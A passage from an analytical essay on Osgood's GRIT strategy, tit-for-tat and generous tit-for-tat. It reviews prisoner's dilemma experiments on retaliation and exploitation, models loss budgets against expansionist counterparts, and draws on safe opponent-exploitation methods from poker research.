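Generous tit-for-tat, which the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in the early 1990s, deals with accidents by forgiving some defections at random. A player using it always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. With the payoffs used here, a counterpart that defects once gains 2 points in that round. If it cooperates in the next round, it loses 3 points with probability 1 − *q*, the chance that the generous player retaliates. The counterpart therefore gains on average from a single defection if 2 > 3(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3, so the generous player can safely forgive up to one defection in three.

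When two players both forgive at that rate, one accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. The forgiveness has to be random, because if a player forgave every third defection on schedule, its opponent would save its defections for those rounds.

A generous player loses more against a counterpart that always defects. After the first round, that counterpart averages 2.33 points a round and the generous player 0.67, compared with 1 each in deadlock. Over thirty rounds, the generous player falls about 11 points behind deadlock, while a tit-for-tat player falls only 1 point behind. A patient counterpart with ordinary payoffs would still prefer the 3 points it gets by cooperating. One that prefers conflict would keep defecting and collecting the extra points indefinitely, so the initiator should count each forgiven defection against its loss budget.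 With a budget of 5 points, it would stop forgiving after thirteen rounds.

Some people play roughly this way without instruction. In *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), the biologists Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had people play the game both with simultaneous moves and in turns. About 30 per cent used something like generous tit-for-tat. The other 70 per cent followed a strategy called Pavlov, repeating a move that had just paid well and changing one that had not. The generous players earned more when players took turns, as they do in GRIT. But the Pavlov players also exploited cooperators more readily than the theory had predicted, so an initiator that forgives generously should expect some counterparts to take advantage of it.

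*Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* provides further evidence that people notice how the other side responds to them. Forty-one West German adolescents played three games of 100 rounds against a computer programmed with two versions of tit-for-tat that responded only some of the time. The best reply differed between the two versions, and the players' cooperation varied accordingly. Unexpectedly, players who received a hint about the computer's strategy cooperated more, even when this reduced their earnings.

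### Experiments on retaliation

Several laboratory studies varied how a player responded to hostility while keeping the rest of the player's behaviour fairly constant. Their findings agree most about complete pacifism. Keiffer and Deutsch reviewed earlier work in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967) and concluded that selfish or competitive players exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. They cited, among other studies, *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* by Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965).

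Keiffer and Deutsch then recruited 192 people from Teachers College and the actors' union in New York for six versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A programmed player always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation overall. In five of the six games, subjects were most likely to exploit the player that always cooperated, defecting even when they expected it to cooperate. In the sixth, the payoffs encouraged subjects to cooperate from the start, and unconditional cooperation strengthened that tendency.

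The samples were small because Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first thirty rounds, which left six subjects, or six groups in one game, for each combination of game and strategy. Each subject met all the strategies in turn, supposedly with a new partner each time, but the later rounds were unusable because subjects played very differently after facing constant defection. This suggests that people carry the effects of harsh treatment by one opponent over to the next.

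Copying a defection punishes it and also withholds cooperation. Deutsch and colleagues tried to separate these effects in an experiment published in September 1967. An accomplice responded to uncooperative subjects by turning the other cheek, punishing them as a deterrent, or using a nonpunitive strategy of self-defense without retaliation. The nonpunitive strategy drew the most cooperation. Deutsch thought it worked because it neither returned hostility nor rewarded it.

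This is the best experimental support for restoring the earlier position and doing no more. It also fits the inequality, because an accomplice that sees every hostile act can remove the profit from all of them. It does not show what an initiator should do when it misses some encroachments, in which case the inequality implies that an added penalty is needed.

Deutsch (1967), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, described a repeat of the experiment. The first results had matched his expectations so closely that he automated the procedure, in case the experimenter had been influencing the subjects. The new results were very similar, except that turning the other cheek did less well in the "Reformed Sinner" conditions, in which the accomplice started out hostile and then reformed. A government that adopts GRIT in the middle of an arms race is in much the same position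 as the reformed sinner, so the weaker result is more relevant to Osgood's strategy.

It is less clear how severe retaliation should be. Gruder and Duslak (1973), in *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game*, thought earlier experiments had not separated the effects of retaliation from those of other differences between strategies. They programmed opponents to retaliate a little, a lot or not at all. Players cooperated most with the mildly retaliatory opponent, less with the highly retaliatory one and least with the pacifist. The gaps grew as play went on, which is evidence against the idea that persistence alone will shame an exploiter into cooperating.

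Paying to punish a partner may not be worthwhile when a player can stop cooperating instead. Jiang, in *Punishment Not a Succesful Play*, reported on a 2008 study by Nowak and other Harvard researchers that also let players of the prisoner's dilemma pay to punish their partners. The results suggested that costly punishment was not an effective strategy. This suggests that an initiator would do better to pause its concessions than to inflict damage.

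Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, studied real pairs of players rather than programmed opponents. In pairs that settled into a high level of cooperation, one player signalled by cooperating more often than the other, but also retaliated when the other did not cooperate. Santa-Barbara called this cautious trust, and it resembles GRIT with the firmness rule added. In pairs that ended in lasting conflict, the signalling was inappropriate, the firmness was missing, or both. But Santa-Barbara did not assign anyone to be firm, so players may have found it easier to combine trust and firmness with partners who were inclined to cooperate anyway.

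Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, came closest to testing the full sequence of resisting and then conciliating. Each of 60 women first threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a subject carried out the threat, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her in return. It then began making honest promises to cooperate. At first, the women who had lost ten points cooperated more than those who had lost five or twenty, as the idea of a matched response would predict. But they did not cooperate significantly more than the women who had lost nothing. If the groups were equal, each had only about fifteen women, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

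The advantage of matching also faded. Lindskold and colleagues thought it faded because their opponent kept cooperating even when subjects exploited its promises. If they were right, an initiator that answers only the first encroachment will soon lose whatever that answer gained.

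## Laboratory tests of the rules used together

An initiator following Osgood would announce its steps, carry them out and resist encroachment in the same campaign. From the late 1970s, Lindskold and other psychologists tested this combination against simpler strategies. Two of their results bear on exploitation. Competitive people cooperated with a GRIT player, and GRIT still raised cooperation when the other player could see the initiator's move before choosing.

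### Thirty rounds against a programmed player

In the usual experiment, a person plays thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated player. The simulated player cooperates half the time for the first ten rounds, which gives the pair an uneasy history. It follows the strategy under test for the next ten, then cooperates in all of the last ten, even if the person defects.

In the last block, the subject can exploit the other player without retaliation. As in the unconditional series discussed earlier, a subject who defected throughout would collect 50 points instead of 30. A subject who cooperates anyway must think the arrangement is fair, be cooperating out of habit, or not have noticed that retaliation has stopped.

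*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) used a simulated GRIT player that made a general statement of intent, announced specific choices and sometimes retaliated when subjects exploited it. This strategy covers the rules on announcing and carrying out steps and adds retaliation, but it leaves out most of the rules that limit the initiator's losses. The game had only two choices and one kind of move, so the player could not graduate the size of its steps under Rule 3 or vary their sphere under Rule 4. Subjects also could not remove the player's capacity to retaliate, however often they exploited it, whereas a government has to protect its own.

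### GRIT against other strategies

Lindskold and Collins had 32 individuals and 32 groups each play against one of four strategies. These were GRIT, a competitive strategy that used announcements to deceive, a silent tit-for-tat, and a control that cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both individuals and groups.

Lindskold and Collins concluded that GRIT worked as well with groups as with individuals. This is encouraging because governments make decisions in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. But if the conditions were equal in size, only eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

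GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last block, when all four simulated players were cooperating steadily and making no announcements. Perhaps steady cooperation eventually won over the subjects who had faced the other strategies, in which case GRIT brings cooperation sooner but not more of it. Or perhaps the GRIT subjects began to cooperate less once the announcements and retaliation ended. The second possibility is more worrying for an initiator, because it would mean that the strategy's effect wears off when those measures stop.

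The comparison with tit-for-tat was also uneven, since the GRIT player talked and the tit-for-tat player did not. In the arms race experiment described earlier, Betz removed that difference by testing both strategies with and without communication. GRIT still drew more cooperation, but subjects took advantage of it more often.

Both findings can be true because a player that cooperates more often gives others more chances to exploit it. In the invented example below, each strategy runs for ten rounds with the payoffs used earlier. The subject facing tit-for-tat cooperates twice and then defects for the rest of the game.

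| | Against GRIT | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both cooperate | 6 | 2 |
| Rounds in which the subject exploits the initiator | 3 | 1 |
| Rounds in which both defect | 1 | 7 |
| Initiator's points | 19 | 13 |
| Subject's points | 34 | 18 |

The GRIT initiator is exploited in three times as many rounds as the tit-for-tat initiator but still earns 6 points more. Ten rounds of deadlock would have earned it only 10 points. If the initiator cares only about its own score, it should choose GRIT. But the subject finishes 15 points ahead of the initiator under GRIT, compared with 5 under tit-for-tat. If a lead can be turned into military or economic power, the initiator may be better off with the lower score and smaller gap of tit-for-tat.

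Betz thought GRIT might need modifying to prevent exploitation, and a 1995 experiment tested one obvious modification, combining it with tit-for-tat. In a six-choice prisoner's dilemma, 120 people played against either standard GRIT or the combination, with varying amounts of communication. The combination offered no advantage. Standard GRIT in these experiments usually includes some retaliation already, so copying the other player's moves may have added little. The result is evidence against trying to repair GRIT by making it answer each move more exactly. It is less relevant to a loss budget, which determines when an initiator stops.

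### Players inclined to compete

In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais classified 87 people as cooperators or competitors before they played the thirty rounds. In the middle block the simulated player used GRIT, used tit-for-tat or cooperated every time. Both cooperators and competitors responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

This is the best laboratory evidence that GRIT can work on people inclined to exploit others. The competitors had the same opportunity to exploit the player that always cooperated, and its generosity did not get them to cooperate. The player using GRIT was also generous, but it explained its cooperation and countered exploitation.

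The result is more surprising given earlier work on tit-for-tat. *Influence Strategies*, a review by Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes of research on matching and reciprocity, cites several experiments in which tit-for-tat was very effective. But it also describes a 1975 study by Kuhlman and Marshello in which the strategy's success depended on the other player's goal. Tit-for-tat worked best with individualists, who try to maximise their own score, and failed with competitors, who try to beat the other player. Cooperative players responded better to constant cooperation, presumably because tit-for-tat punished them for occasional lapses.

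Some arithmetic shows why competitors are so hard to reach. Suppose a competitor values its own points minus a fraction *s* of the other player's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3(1 − *s*) a round to it and deadlock is worth 1 − *s*. As *s* approaches 1, both values approach zero and it has almost nothing to gain by ending the deadlock. If *w* is again the weight a player gives each round relative to the one before, steady cooperation is its best reply to tit-for-tat only when

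*w* ≥ (2 + 3*s*)/(3 + 2*s*).

For a player that ignores the other's score, this gives the two thirds found earlier. If *s* is one half, *w* must be at least 0.875. A player that cares only about the difference between the scores would have to value the future as much as the present.

Retaliation alone therefore should not have led a pure competitor to cooperate, so the competitors who cooperated with GRIT must have wanted something besides winning. In ratings after the game, the competitors described people in general as more competitive and less truthful than the cooperators did. Someone who expects to be cheated may compete in self-defence, and has less reason to do so against a player that announces its moves and keeps its word. Some of Lindskold's competitors may thus have been closer to fearful counterparts than to expansionist ones. The ratings are not conclusive, because the competitors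 also described themselves as more competitive, and the game itself may have influenced both answers.

Tit-for-tat may have failed in 1983 partly because subjects had so little time to recognize it. They had just played ten rounds against someone who cooperated half the time, and they had to notice that the silent player was now copying them. Each copied move doubles the odds that the player is copying rather than choosing at random. After four such moves the odds have grown sixteenfold, but nearly half the block is over. A GRIT player can shorten this delay by announcing its moves in advance.

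An expansionist counterpart may resemble Kuhlman and Marshello's individualists more than a competitor, because it need not care about finishing ahead of the other side. Individualists responded best to tit-for-tat, which favours an initiator that retaliates reliably. But if the initiator stops retaliating and keeps cooperating, a counterpart that maximises its own score would defect every time.

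### Exposing the initiator's move

A conciliatory government usually has to act first, so its rival can see the concession before deciding how to respond. Experiments with simultaneous moves avoid this problem. Tit-for-tat does best when the order is reversed and the other player commits first. Pruitt and colleagues compare this to a landlord who collects the rent before letting the tenant move in, so that the tenant cannot enjoy the flat without paying.

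Lindskold's 1979 experiment also tested GRIT in the less favourable order. Of its 96 subjects, half women and half men, some chose before the simulated player in each round, some after it and some at the same time. In the middle block, the simulated player either used GRIT, including some retaliation, or, as a control, went on cooperating half the time. Among subjects facing the control, those who chose second cooperated less than the others. GRIT produced more cooperation than the control in all three orders, even when subjects could see the simulated player's cooperative move and exploit it safely in that round.

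The difference persisted in the last block, when the simulated player no longer retaliated. Lindskold concluded that GRIT works even when the initiator is especially vulnerable, as initiators normally are in real conflicts.

This is strong evidence that GRIT does better than erratic behaviour, but subjects can cooperate more than in the control condition and still exploit the initiator a great deal. If GRIT raised cooperation from 20 to 45 per cent, it would be a clear success, yet subjects would still defect in most of the rounds in which the initiator cooperated.

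A reputation for firmness could explain why the effect outlasted the retaliation. Pruitt and colleagues describe a 1984 negotiation experiment by McGillicuddy, Pruitt and Syna in which people first watched how their future opponent treated someone else. They later conceded more to an opponent who had reciprocated than to one who had conceded quickly or hardly at all. They rated the reciprocating opponent stronger than the soft one and fairer than the tough one. A GRIT player that has kept its promises and answered some exploitation may have a similar reputation for fairness and strength by the start of the last block.

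Such a reputation lasts only while nobody tests it. Suppose a subject thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the simulated player still retaliates, and that a retaliating player would answer any one defection 80 per cent of the time. By defecting once and then cooperating, the subject gains 2 points immediately but risks losing 3 in the next round. Defecting therefore raises the subject's expected score only if the chance that the player still retaliates is below 83 per cent. At 90 per cent, the subject cooperates and never discovers that retaliation has ended. But if the subject defects once out of curiosity and the player does not retaliate, the subject's estimate of that chance falls to 64 per cent, and exploitation then looks profitable.

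Some of the cooperation in the last block may therefore come from subjects who did not check. An expansionist counterpart has a strong reason to check, and a government has years to do it. This also fits the fading advantage that Lindskold and Collins found in 1978. Lindskold's 1979 result does not rule out the same fading, because the average over ten rounds can still show a difference that shrinks towards the end. An initiator should stay able and willing to retaliate after cooperation has begun, even if it rarely has to.

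### Exploiters who wait

In the thirty-round experiments, a subject gains no more from a betrayal in round 25 than from one in round 5. Subjects therefore have no reason to build up trust in order to gain more from a later betrayal, as an expansionist counterpart might.

The experiment in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* did provide that reason. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and randomly assigned each to be hostile or benign in every game. In the second of two rounds, hostile players received $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. For benign players, these amounts were reversed. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was of either type.

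Hostile players cooperated most often when the first round was worth least. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. The two types were about equally common overall, so cooperation at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence that a partner was benign. Rule 3 allows an initiator to take a larger step once a small one has been reciprocated, but the initiator then has little protection if the next step is much larger.

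Refusals to cooperate were hard to interpret too. Even when both players were benign and had been told that their partner had a two-thirds chance of being benign, mutual cooperation in the second round never exceeded 54 per cent. A benign player who defected in the first round tended to remain suspicious after seeing the partner cooperate. An initiator that treats every refusal to cooperate as a sign of ambition will misjudge many fearful counterparts.

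This experiment tested Kydd's theory of costly signals, not GRIT, and the players could not announce their intentions. Announcements might have helped benign players recognise each other, but they might equally have helped hostile players deceive others, as the competitive strategy in the 1978 experiment was designed to do.

### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes defend laboratory games against the frequent criticism that their subjects are students rather than policymakers. They argue that inexperienced subjects should stray further from rational behaviour than policymakers do, so if students still respond in the direction that a rational model predicts, policymakers probably will as well. Yoder and Haynes are less confident that the effects would be the same size among policymakers.

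Their defence supports Kydd's theory more than Osgood's. A perfectly calculating subject would defect in all of the last ten rounds against a simulated GRIT player, because the subject's choices would not change that player's behaviour. GRIT's success in those rounds depends on people not calculating this way, or not knowing that they can defect safely. If policymakers are more calculating than students, they may also exploit GRIT more.

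Small stakes raise a similar doubt, since it is easy to be generous when little depends on the outcome. But in a bargaining experiment that Deutsch reported, repeated at eight sites in Europe and the United States, people bargaining for money cooperated more than people bargaining for points. Real stakes can evidently make people take mutual benefit more seriously. It would be rash to extend this to territory or weapons, where a government that loses once may be weaker in every later round. Deutsch also reported that bargainers of unequal power bluffed somewhat more than equals.

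The same bargaining experiment gave markedly different results across sites, and the American sites differed from each other as much as the countries did. Lindskold took part in three of the five GRIT experiments described here, and two of those three came at least partly from Ohio University. Independent replications elsewhere would therefore be more useful than further small variations on the same design.

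In all of these games, mutual cooperation also earns both players more points than deadlock, but governments in a negotiation may not prefer cooperation. In the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to argue that Washington did not want an agreement at the time, so the two governments were not in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, laboratory results on how to escape a prisoner's dilemma would not have shown Soviet negotiators how to get an agreement.

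The review *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* (1990) identifies a broader difficulty in applying such research to nations, that of establishing how processes within and between individuals connect with the behaviour of states. A subject who decides to trust a simulated player can cooperate in the next round, whereas a minister who decides to trust another state may first have to persuade colleagues, generals and voters, any of whom can delay or reverse the response.

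It is also unclear which part of GRIT produced the cooperation. The GRIT player announced its moves, kept its promises and punished some exploitation, while the rival strategies differed from it in several of these respects at once. Separating the effects would require an experiment that compared announcements alone, retaliation alone, both together and neither, with the same underlying pattern of cooperation in each case. Until someone does this, the results support adopting the whole combination, but not adopting its generous parts without the retaliation, the part an initiator may be most tempted to neglect.

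Defenders of GRIT can answer that some features of the experiments made success harder. The simulated player had to overcome ten rounds of erratic behaviour, and in Lindskold's 1979 experiment it sometimes revealed its move before the subject chose. It then kept cooperating without retaliating, which a sensible government would not do. If GRIT increases cooperation under those conditions, it may do better when the initiator stays firm and can vary the size of its steps. Defenders can also argue that critics need a better alternative, since neither tit-for-tat nor constant cooperation made the competitors in the 1983 experiment any more cooperative.

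Evidence from relations between states partly supports the laboratory results. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of nations. The laboratory and international studies both indicate that a policy of general reciprocity, combined with unilateral initiatives to break out of mutual competition, can generally bring an adversary to cooperate. This agreement matters because the international studies do not have the laboratory's small stakes and student subjects.

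However, the policy Patchen found effective is more guarded than Osgood's. The initiator normally reciprocates hostility, and makes unearned concessions to escape a deadlock. Patchen's conclusion therefore supports the opening steps of GRIT more than the open-ended persistence that Rule 9 requires.

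## How much an expansionist counterpart can still take

The thirty-round experiments could not show how much an initiator loses in total when each exploited step leaves it weaker. One way to trace those losses is to combine Osgood's protective rules into one procedure and run it against counterparts that behave in different ways.

### The rules as one procedure

An initiator that follows Osgood, answers encroachment and keeps a loss budget does seven things in each round.

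1. It announces a step, with a date and an invitation to reciprocate.
2. It carries out the step on that date, whatever has happened since.
3. It observes the counterpart for a fixed period, in other spheres as well as the one it chose for the step.
4. It classifies what it sees as reciprocation, silence or encroachment.
5. If it finds an encroachment, it takes back what it lost and adds any penalty it has decided on. It announces nothing new until the counterpart withdraws.
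6. It sets the size of the next step, which is larger after reciprocation and the same after silence.
7. It subtracts unreciprocated losses from the loss budget. If the next step is larger than what remains, it reduces the step to fit, and it stops when nothing remains.

Osgood's ten rules contain neither the answer to encroachment nor the budget.

Classifying a counterpart's response is hard because the counterpart can reciprocate and encroach in the same round. If it disbands one brigade and moves another closer to the border, an initiator that wants its policy to succeed may record only the disbandment. The initiator should therefore record reciprocal steps and encroachments separately.

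This example uses the earlier figures of 100 units of capacity, a deterrence floor of 60 and a first step of 2 units. Osgood gave no rate for increasing the steps, so the example assumes that the initiator doubles the step after each reciprocation. An equal reciprocation offsets the step it answers, so only unanswered steps and encroachments count as losses. The initiator takes back every encroachment it detects but adds no penalty. Its loss budget is 10 units, enough for the five unanswered steps that the earlier stopping rule allowed.

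### Four counterparts

| Counterpart | What it does | Loss without a budget | Loss with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | Ignores three steps, then reciprocates | 6 | 6 |
| Open exploiter | Accepts every step and gives nothing | 40, after 20 steps | 10, after 5 steps |
| Slicer | Reciprocates every step but takes 1 unit a round elsewhere | 40, after about 57 rounds, and still rising | The same |
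| Patient imitator | Reciprocates until a step is large enough to exploit | 16, in one step | 10, in one step |

With the fearful counterpart, the initiator is 6 units worse off before cooperation begins. It needs a budget of at least 8 units to reach cooperation, because the budget must also cover the fourth step. With a budget of 4, it would have stopped after two steps and mistaken a fearful government for an expansionist one.

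The open exploiter is the easiest of the three expansionists to deal with because it does not hide that it gives nothing back. Osgood's rules halt the steps only at the floor, while a budget halts them when the loss is a quarter as large.

The slicer reciprocates every step, so the conciliatory policy looks like a success. The initiator detects and reverses 30 per cent of the slicer's encroachments, but it still loses an average of 0.7 units a round and reaches its floor after about 57 rounds. This happens even though it announces its steps, carries them out, keeps them small and answers every encroachment it sees. By then it will have reversed about seventeen encroachments, and may well believe that its firmness is working.

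The budget makes no difference here because the initiator subtracts only the losses it knows about, and it has recovered all of those. It could also subtract an estimate of the losses it missed. If it detects three encroachments in ten, it misses about 2.33 for each one it finds. Counting those would exhaust the budget at the fifth detection, in about the seventeenth round. But the initiator would then only stop making concessions, and the slicer could keep taking a unit a round without them.

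In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, Maass (2025) expects most security competition this century to stay in the gray zone, where aggressors keep below the threshold of armed force that has traditionally justified military retaliation. Defenders there often have an incentive to accept a relative loss rather than risk escalation. The lecture notes *credible commitments* compare a deterrent threat to a tripwire, which the defender sets up and then leaves alone. Osgood's Rules 1 and 2 maintain such a tripwire, but an expansionist who makes only small gains never triggers it.

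The patient imitator reciprocates steps of 2, 4 and 8 units. At the response rates assumed earlier, these three reciprocations reduce the estimated chance that the counterpart is expansionist from 30 per cent to under 1 per cent, so the initiator takes the 16-unit step with great confidence. The imitator then defects. It would have gained 2 units by defecting at the start, but because the initiator followed Rule 3, the initiator now loses 16. If the imitator had waited another round, the initiator could have lost 32, since a step of that size would also have left it above its floor.

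### What turns delay into a limit

An initiator can lose capacity through the steps it takes and through encroachment. Let *B* be its loss budget, *a* the amount the counterpart tries to take by encroachment each round, and *p* the chance that the initiator detects an attempt and reverses it. After *T* rounds the initiator's average loss is at most

*B* + (1 − *p*)*aT*.

*B* stays the same however long the rivalry lasts, but the second term grows every round. A counterpart that used up the 10-unit budget and also encroached at the rate above would bring the initiator to its floor in about 43 rounds. Smaller steps would not help, because the second term does not depend on step size. To limit the total, the initiator has to either make encroachment unprofitable, so that *a* falls to zero, or detect and reverse all of it.

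The budget has to be an amount of loss, not a length of time. In *BL-WoLF*, Conitzer and Sandholm likewise measure how much a player loses while learning an unfamiliar zero-sum game, rather than how many rounds the learning takes. They also assume that the opponent knows both the game and the learner's strategy. An initiator that has published its policy, as GRIT requires, should assume the same of its counterpart.

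The initiator must also detect enough encroachments for its chosen penalty to deter them. By the deterrence inequality derived earlier, an initiator that detects 30 per cent of one-unit encroachments must add a penalty of more than 2.33 units to the unit it takes back. It also misses an average of 2.33 units for each one it finds, so if it could collect the penalty as compensation, it would break even at the point where slicing stopped being profitable. But a penalty larger than the encroachment risks the escalation described earlier. At 60 per cent detection, a penalty of 0.7 units is enough and avoids that risk. Better monitoring can therefore make a smaller penalty sufficient, which heavier weapons can't do.

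The counterpart also has to believe that the initiator will respond. Detection does not deter it if the initiator, like the defenders Maass describes, tolerates small losses to avoid a larger conflict.

Concessions should not make the counterpart stronger. If the slicer gains every unit the initiator loses, the safe total shrinks from 40 units to 25, as calculated earlier, and the initiator reaches its floor after about 36 rounds instead of 57. The exchanges of 1963 mostly avoided this danger. The Clinton St. Quarterly judged that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically, and that neither side gave up anything that would rule out future options.

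Finally, the initiator needs a cap on step size that still applies after reciprocation. An imitator waits as long as the next step, discounted for the delay, is worth more than the present one. If it gives each round nine tenths of the weight of the one before, and sees no value in the reciprocated steps themselves, it will wait whenever steps grow by more than about 11 per cent a round, so doubling them would keep it waiting. Once steps reach the cap, waiting no longer brings a larger one, and the imitator must either exploit a step of that size or keep cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, it does better to cooperate if it gives each round at least two thirds of the weight of the one before and expects the initiator to defect in every round after a betrayal.

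| Condition for a limited loss | What Osgood's rules supply | What the initiator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A total budget | The floor, as an outer limit (Rules 1 and 2) | A smaller fixed total, checked before each step |
| Detection that suits the penalty | Initiator's steps that are easy to verify (Rule 10) | Monitoring of the counterpart's other activities |
| Gains that do not strengthen the counterpart | Variety, so that no one position weakens much (Rule 4) | Steps that hand over nothing usable |
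| A response the counterpart believes | The means to respond (Rules 1 and 2) | A stated intention and a record of acting on it |
| A cap on step size | Nothing, since Rule 3 allows growth after every reciprocation | A maximum that reciprocation alone does not raise |

Osgood thus partly met three of the five conditions, set an outer limit instead of a budget, and set no cap. He could reply that a government that met all five in full would hardly be taking a risk for peace. But most of the additions would not change the opening steps. A fearful counterpart loses nothing if the initiator watches its borders or decides privately when it will stop.

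### Risking only what the opponent has given

Computer scientists who study games such as poker face a similar problem. They use "exploitation" to mean profiting from an opponent's mistakes. A program that departs from sound play to do this can then be exploited by an opponent that made the mistakes on purpose.

Most of this work concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) disproved their earlier conjecture that no player can exploit an opponent without risking this guarantee. A player can safely exploit an opponent if it risks only what the opponent's errors have already given it.

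Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how the method works. An opponent gives a gift when its strategy is not a best reply to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player keeps a running account of gifts, *k*, which starts at zero. Before each round it works out how far a tempting strategy could fall short of the value of the game, *v*, against the worst possible opponent, and uses the strategy only if that shortfall is no larger than *k*. After the round it updates the account:

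*k*(next) = *k* + *u* − *v*.

Here *u* is the player's expected payoff if the opponent played as well as the observed moves allow. This cautious estimate keeps the player from counting luck as a gift. Suppose the value of the game is zero and the opponent has made three errors worth 1 unit each. The player may then try a strategy that could lose 3 units. If the errors were bait and the player loses all 3, it ends at zero, the same as with safe play.

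A player using this method may never be able to take a first risk. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even against any opponent. An opponent that always plays rock therefore gives no gifts under this definition, and the player can never safely start playing paper. An initiator using GRIT in an arms race also starts with a counterpart that has given it nothing. If it risked only what it had received, it would never take the first step, and the deadlock would continue as it does under tit-for-tat.

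The initiator can solve this by opening the account with a balance equal to its loss budget, *B*. If no step *s* exceeds the current balance *k*, and *r* is the value of any reciprocation, the balance after each step is *k* − *s* + *r*, which never falls below zero. The initiator's total concessions therefore never exceed the total reciprocations by more than *B*, whatever the counterpart does. The patient imitator could still exploit a 16-unit step, but if the initiator's budget were 10, the imitator would first have to give 6 units more than it had received, so its net gain from the steps would be at most 10.

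Reciprocation can raise the account in this version, so the size of each credit matters. Unlike in a zero-sum game, one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. A government might give up 8 units by scrapping ships that never threatened the initiator. The initiator should credit only what the act adds to its own security, which here is nothing. It should also leave out goodwill and favourable publicity, however welcome, because these are the easiest things for an exploiter to offer.

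The zero-sum assumption matters less for the guaranteed minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, an initiator can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. Jeary and Turrini developed their version for games too large to solve exactly, and they measure safety against the worst result of the player's starting strategy. A government could likewise use its existing defence policy as the baseline. Other work extends the approach to games in which both sides can gain. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini combine the player's confidence in a prediction with a safety margin for the risk it will tolerate. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests planning as if the opponent will follow the predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise play its own best response.

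Losing a hand of poker does not change the rules of the next hand, but a concession that strengthens the counterpart also lowers the minimum the initiator can secure by returning to its old policy. This difference is harder to deal with. If the initiator keeps measuring its losses against the old minimum, it will appear to have a safe margin when it has none. It therefore has to recalculate the minimum after every loss, just as it does with the deterrence floor.

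### Limits for each round and for the whole game

Several newer methods for poker programs limit the risk in each hand. The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calculates how much the best possible opponent could win against a complete strategy before playing it, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. The check does not use the program's model of its opponent, so a mistaken model can reduce winnings but cannot make play unsafe. An initiator needs the same check before a 16-unit step, and its limit on possible losses should not depend on its estimate that the counterpart is almost certainly fearful.

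But Li and Huang's budget applies to each hand separately. At about 0.15 chips a hand, the guarantee would allow a perfect opponent to win about 120 chips on average over an 800-hand match. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) likewise requires every plan, including those that only probe the opponent, to stay within a fixed distance of a guaranteed result. Like Osgood's small packages, both methods limit how fast a perfect opponent could win but not the total.

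Letting a player's total allowed risk grow slowly enough can protect the player almost as well as capping it. Jeary and Turrini describe an earlier algorithm by McCracken and Bowling in which the player adds a shrinking allowance for risk each round. In one version, the allowance is a constant divided by the round number. If the constant is 2 units, the allowances are 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 and so on. Their total has no upper limit, but it would take more than 200 million rounds to reach 40 units.

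Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, found a way to raise the stakes while limiting the total loss. Their algorithm mixes a safe strategy with one that learns from experience. The learning strategy starts with little weight, which doubles with each new phase. The player can fall 1 unit behind safe play in expectation in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. The algorithm starts a new phase only when it estimates that the player has gained at least as much over safe play as it could have lost in the current phase. By the fifth phase, in which the player could lose 16 units, it is already at least 15 ahead. Its expected loss is therefore never more than 1 unit, however long the game lasts.

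Rule 3 also lets the stakes grow, but it requires only that the counterpart has reciprocated. If the counterpart reciprocates steps of 2, 4 and 8 units equally, the initiator is no further ahead than when it began, so it loses the full 16 units if the counterpart exploits the next step. If each exchange had instead left the initiator ahead by the size of the step, it would have gained 14 units before losing 16. Its net loss would have been 2, the same as if the counterpart had exploited the first step.

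Osgood's defenders could argue that the initiator gains from each exchange because cooperation is better than an arms race. With the payoffs used earlier, the initiator gains 2 points per unit at stake, relative to deadlock, when both sides cooperate and loses 1 when the counterpart takes advantage. The three reciprocated steps would gain 28 points and the betrayal would lose 16, leaving the initiator 12 points ahead of deadlock. This defence is fair when the gains and losses are of the same kind, but it fails if the initiator has saved money and lost a position that money cannot quickly recover.

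### The price of tighter limits

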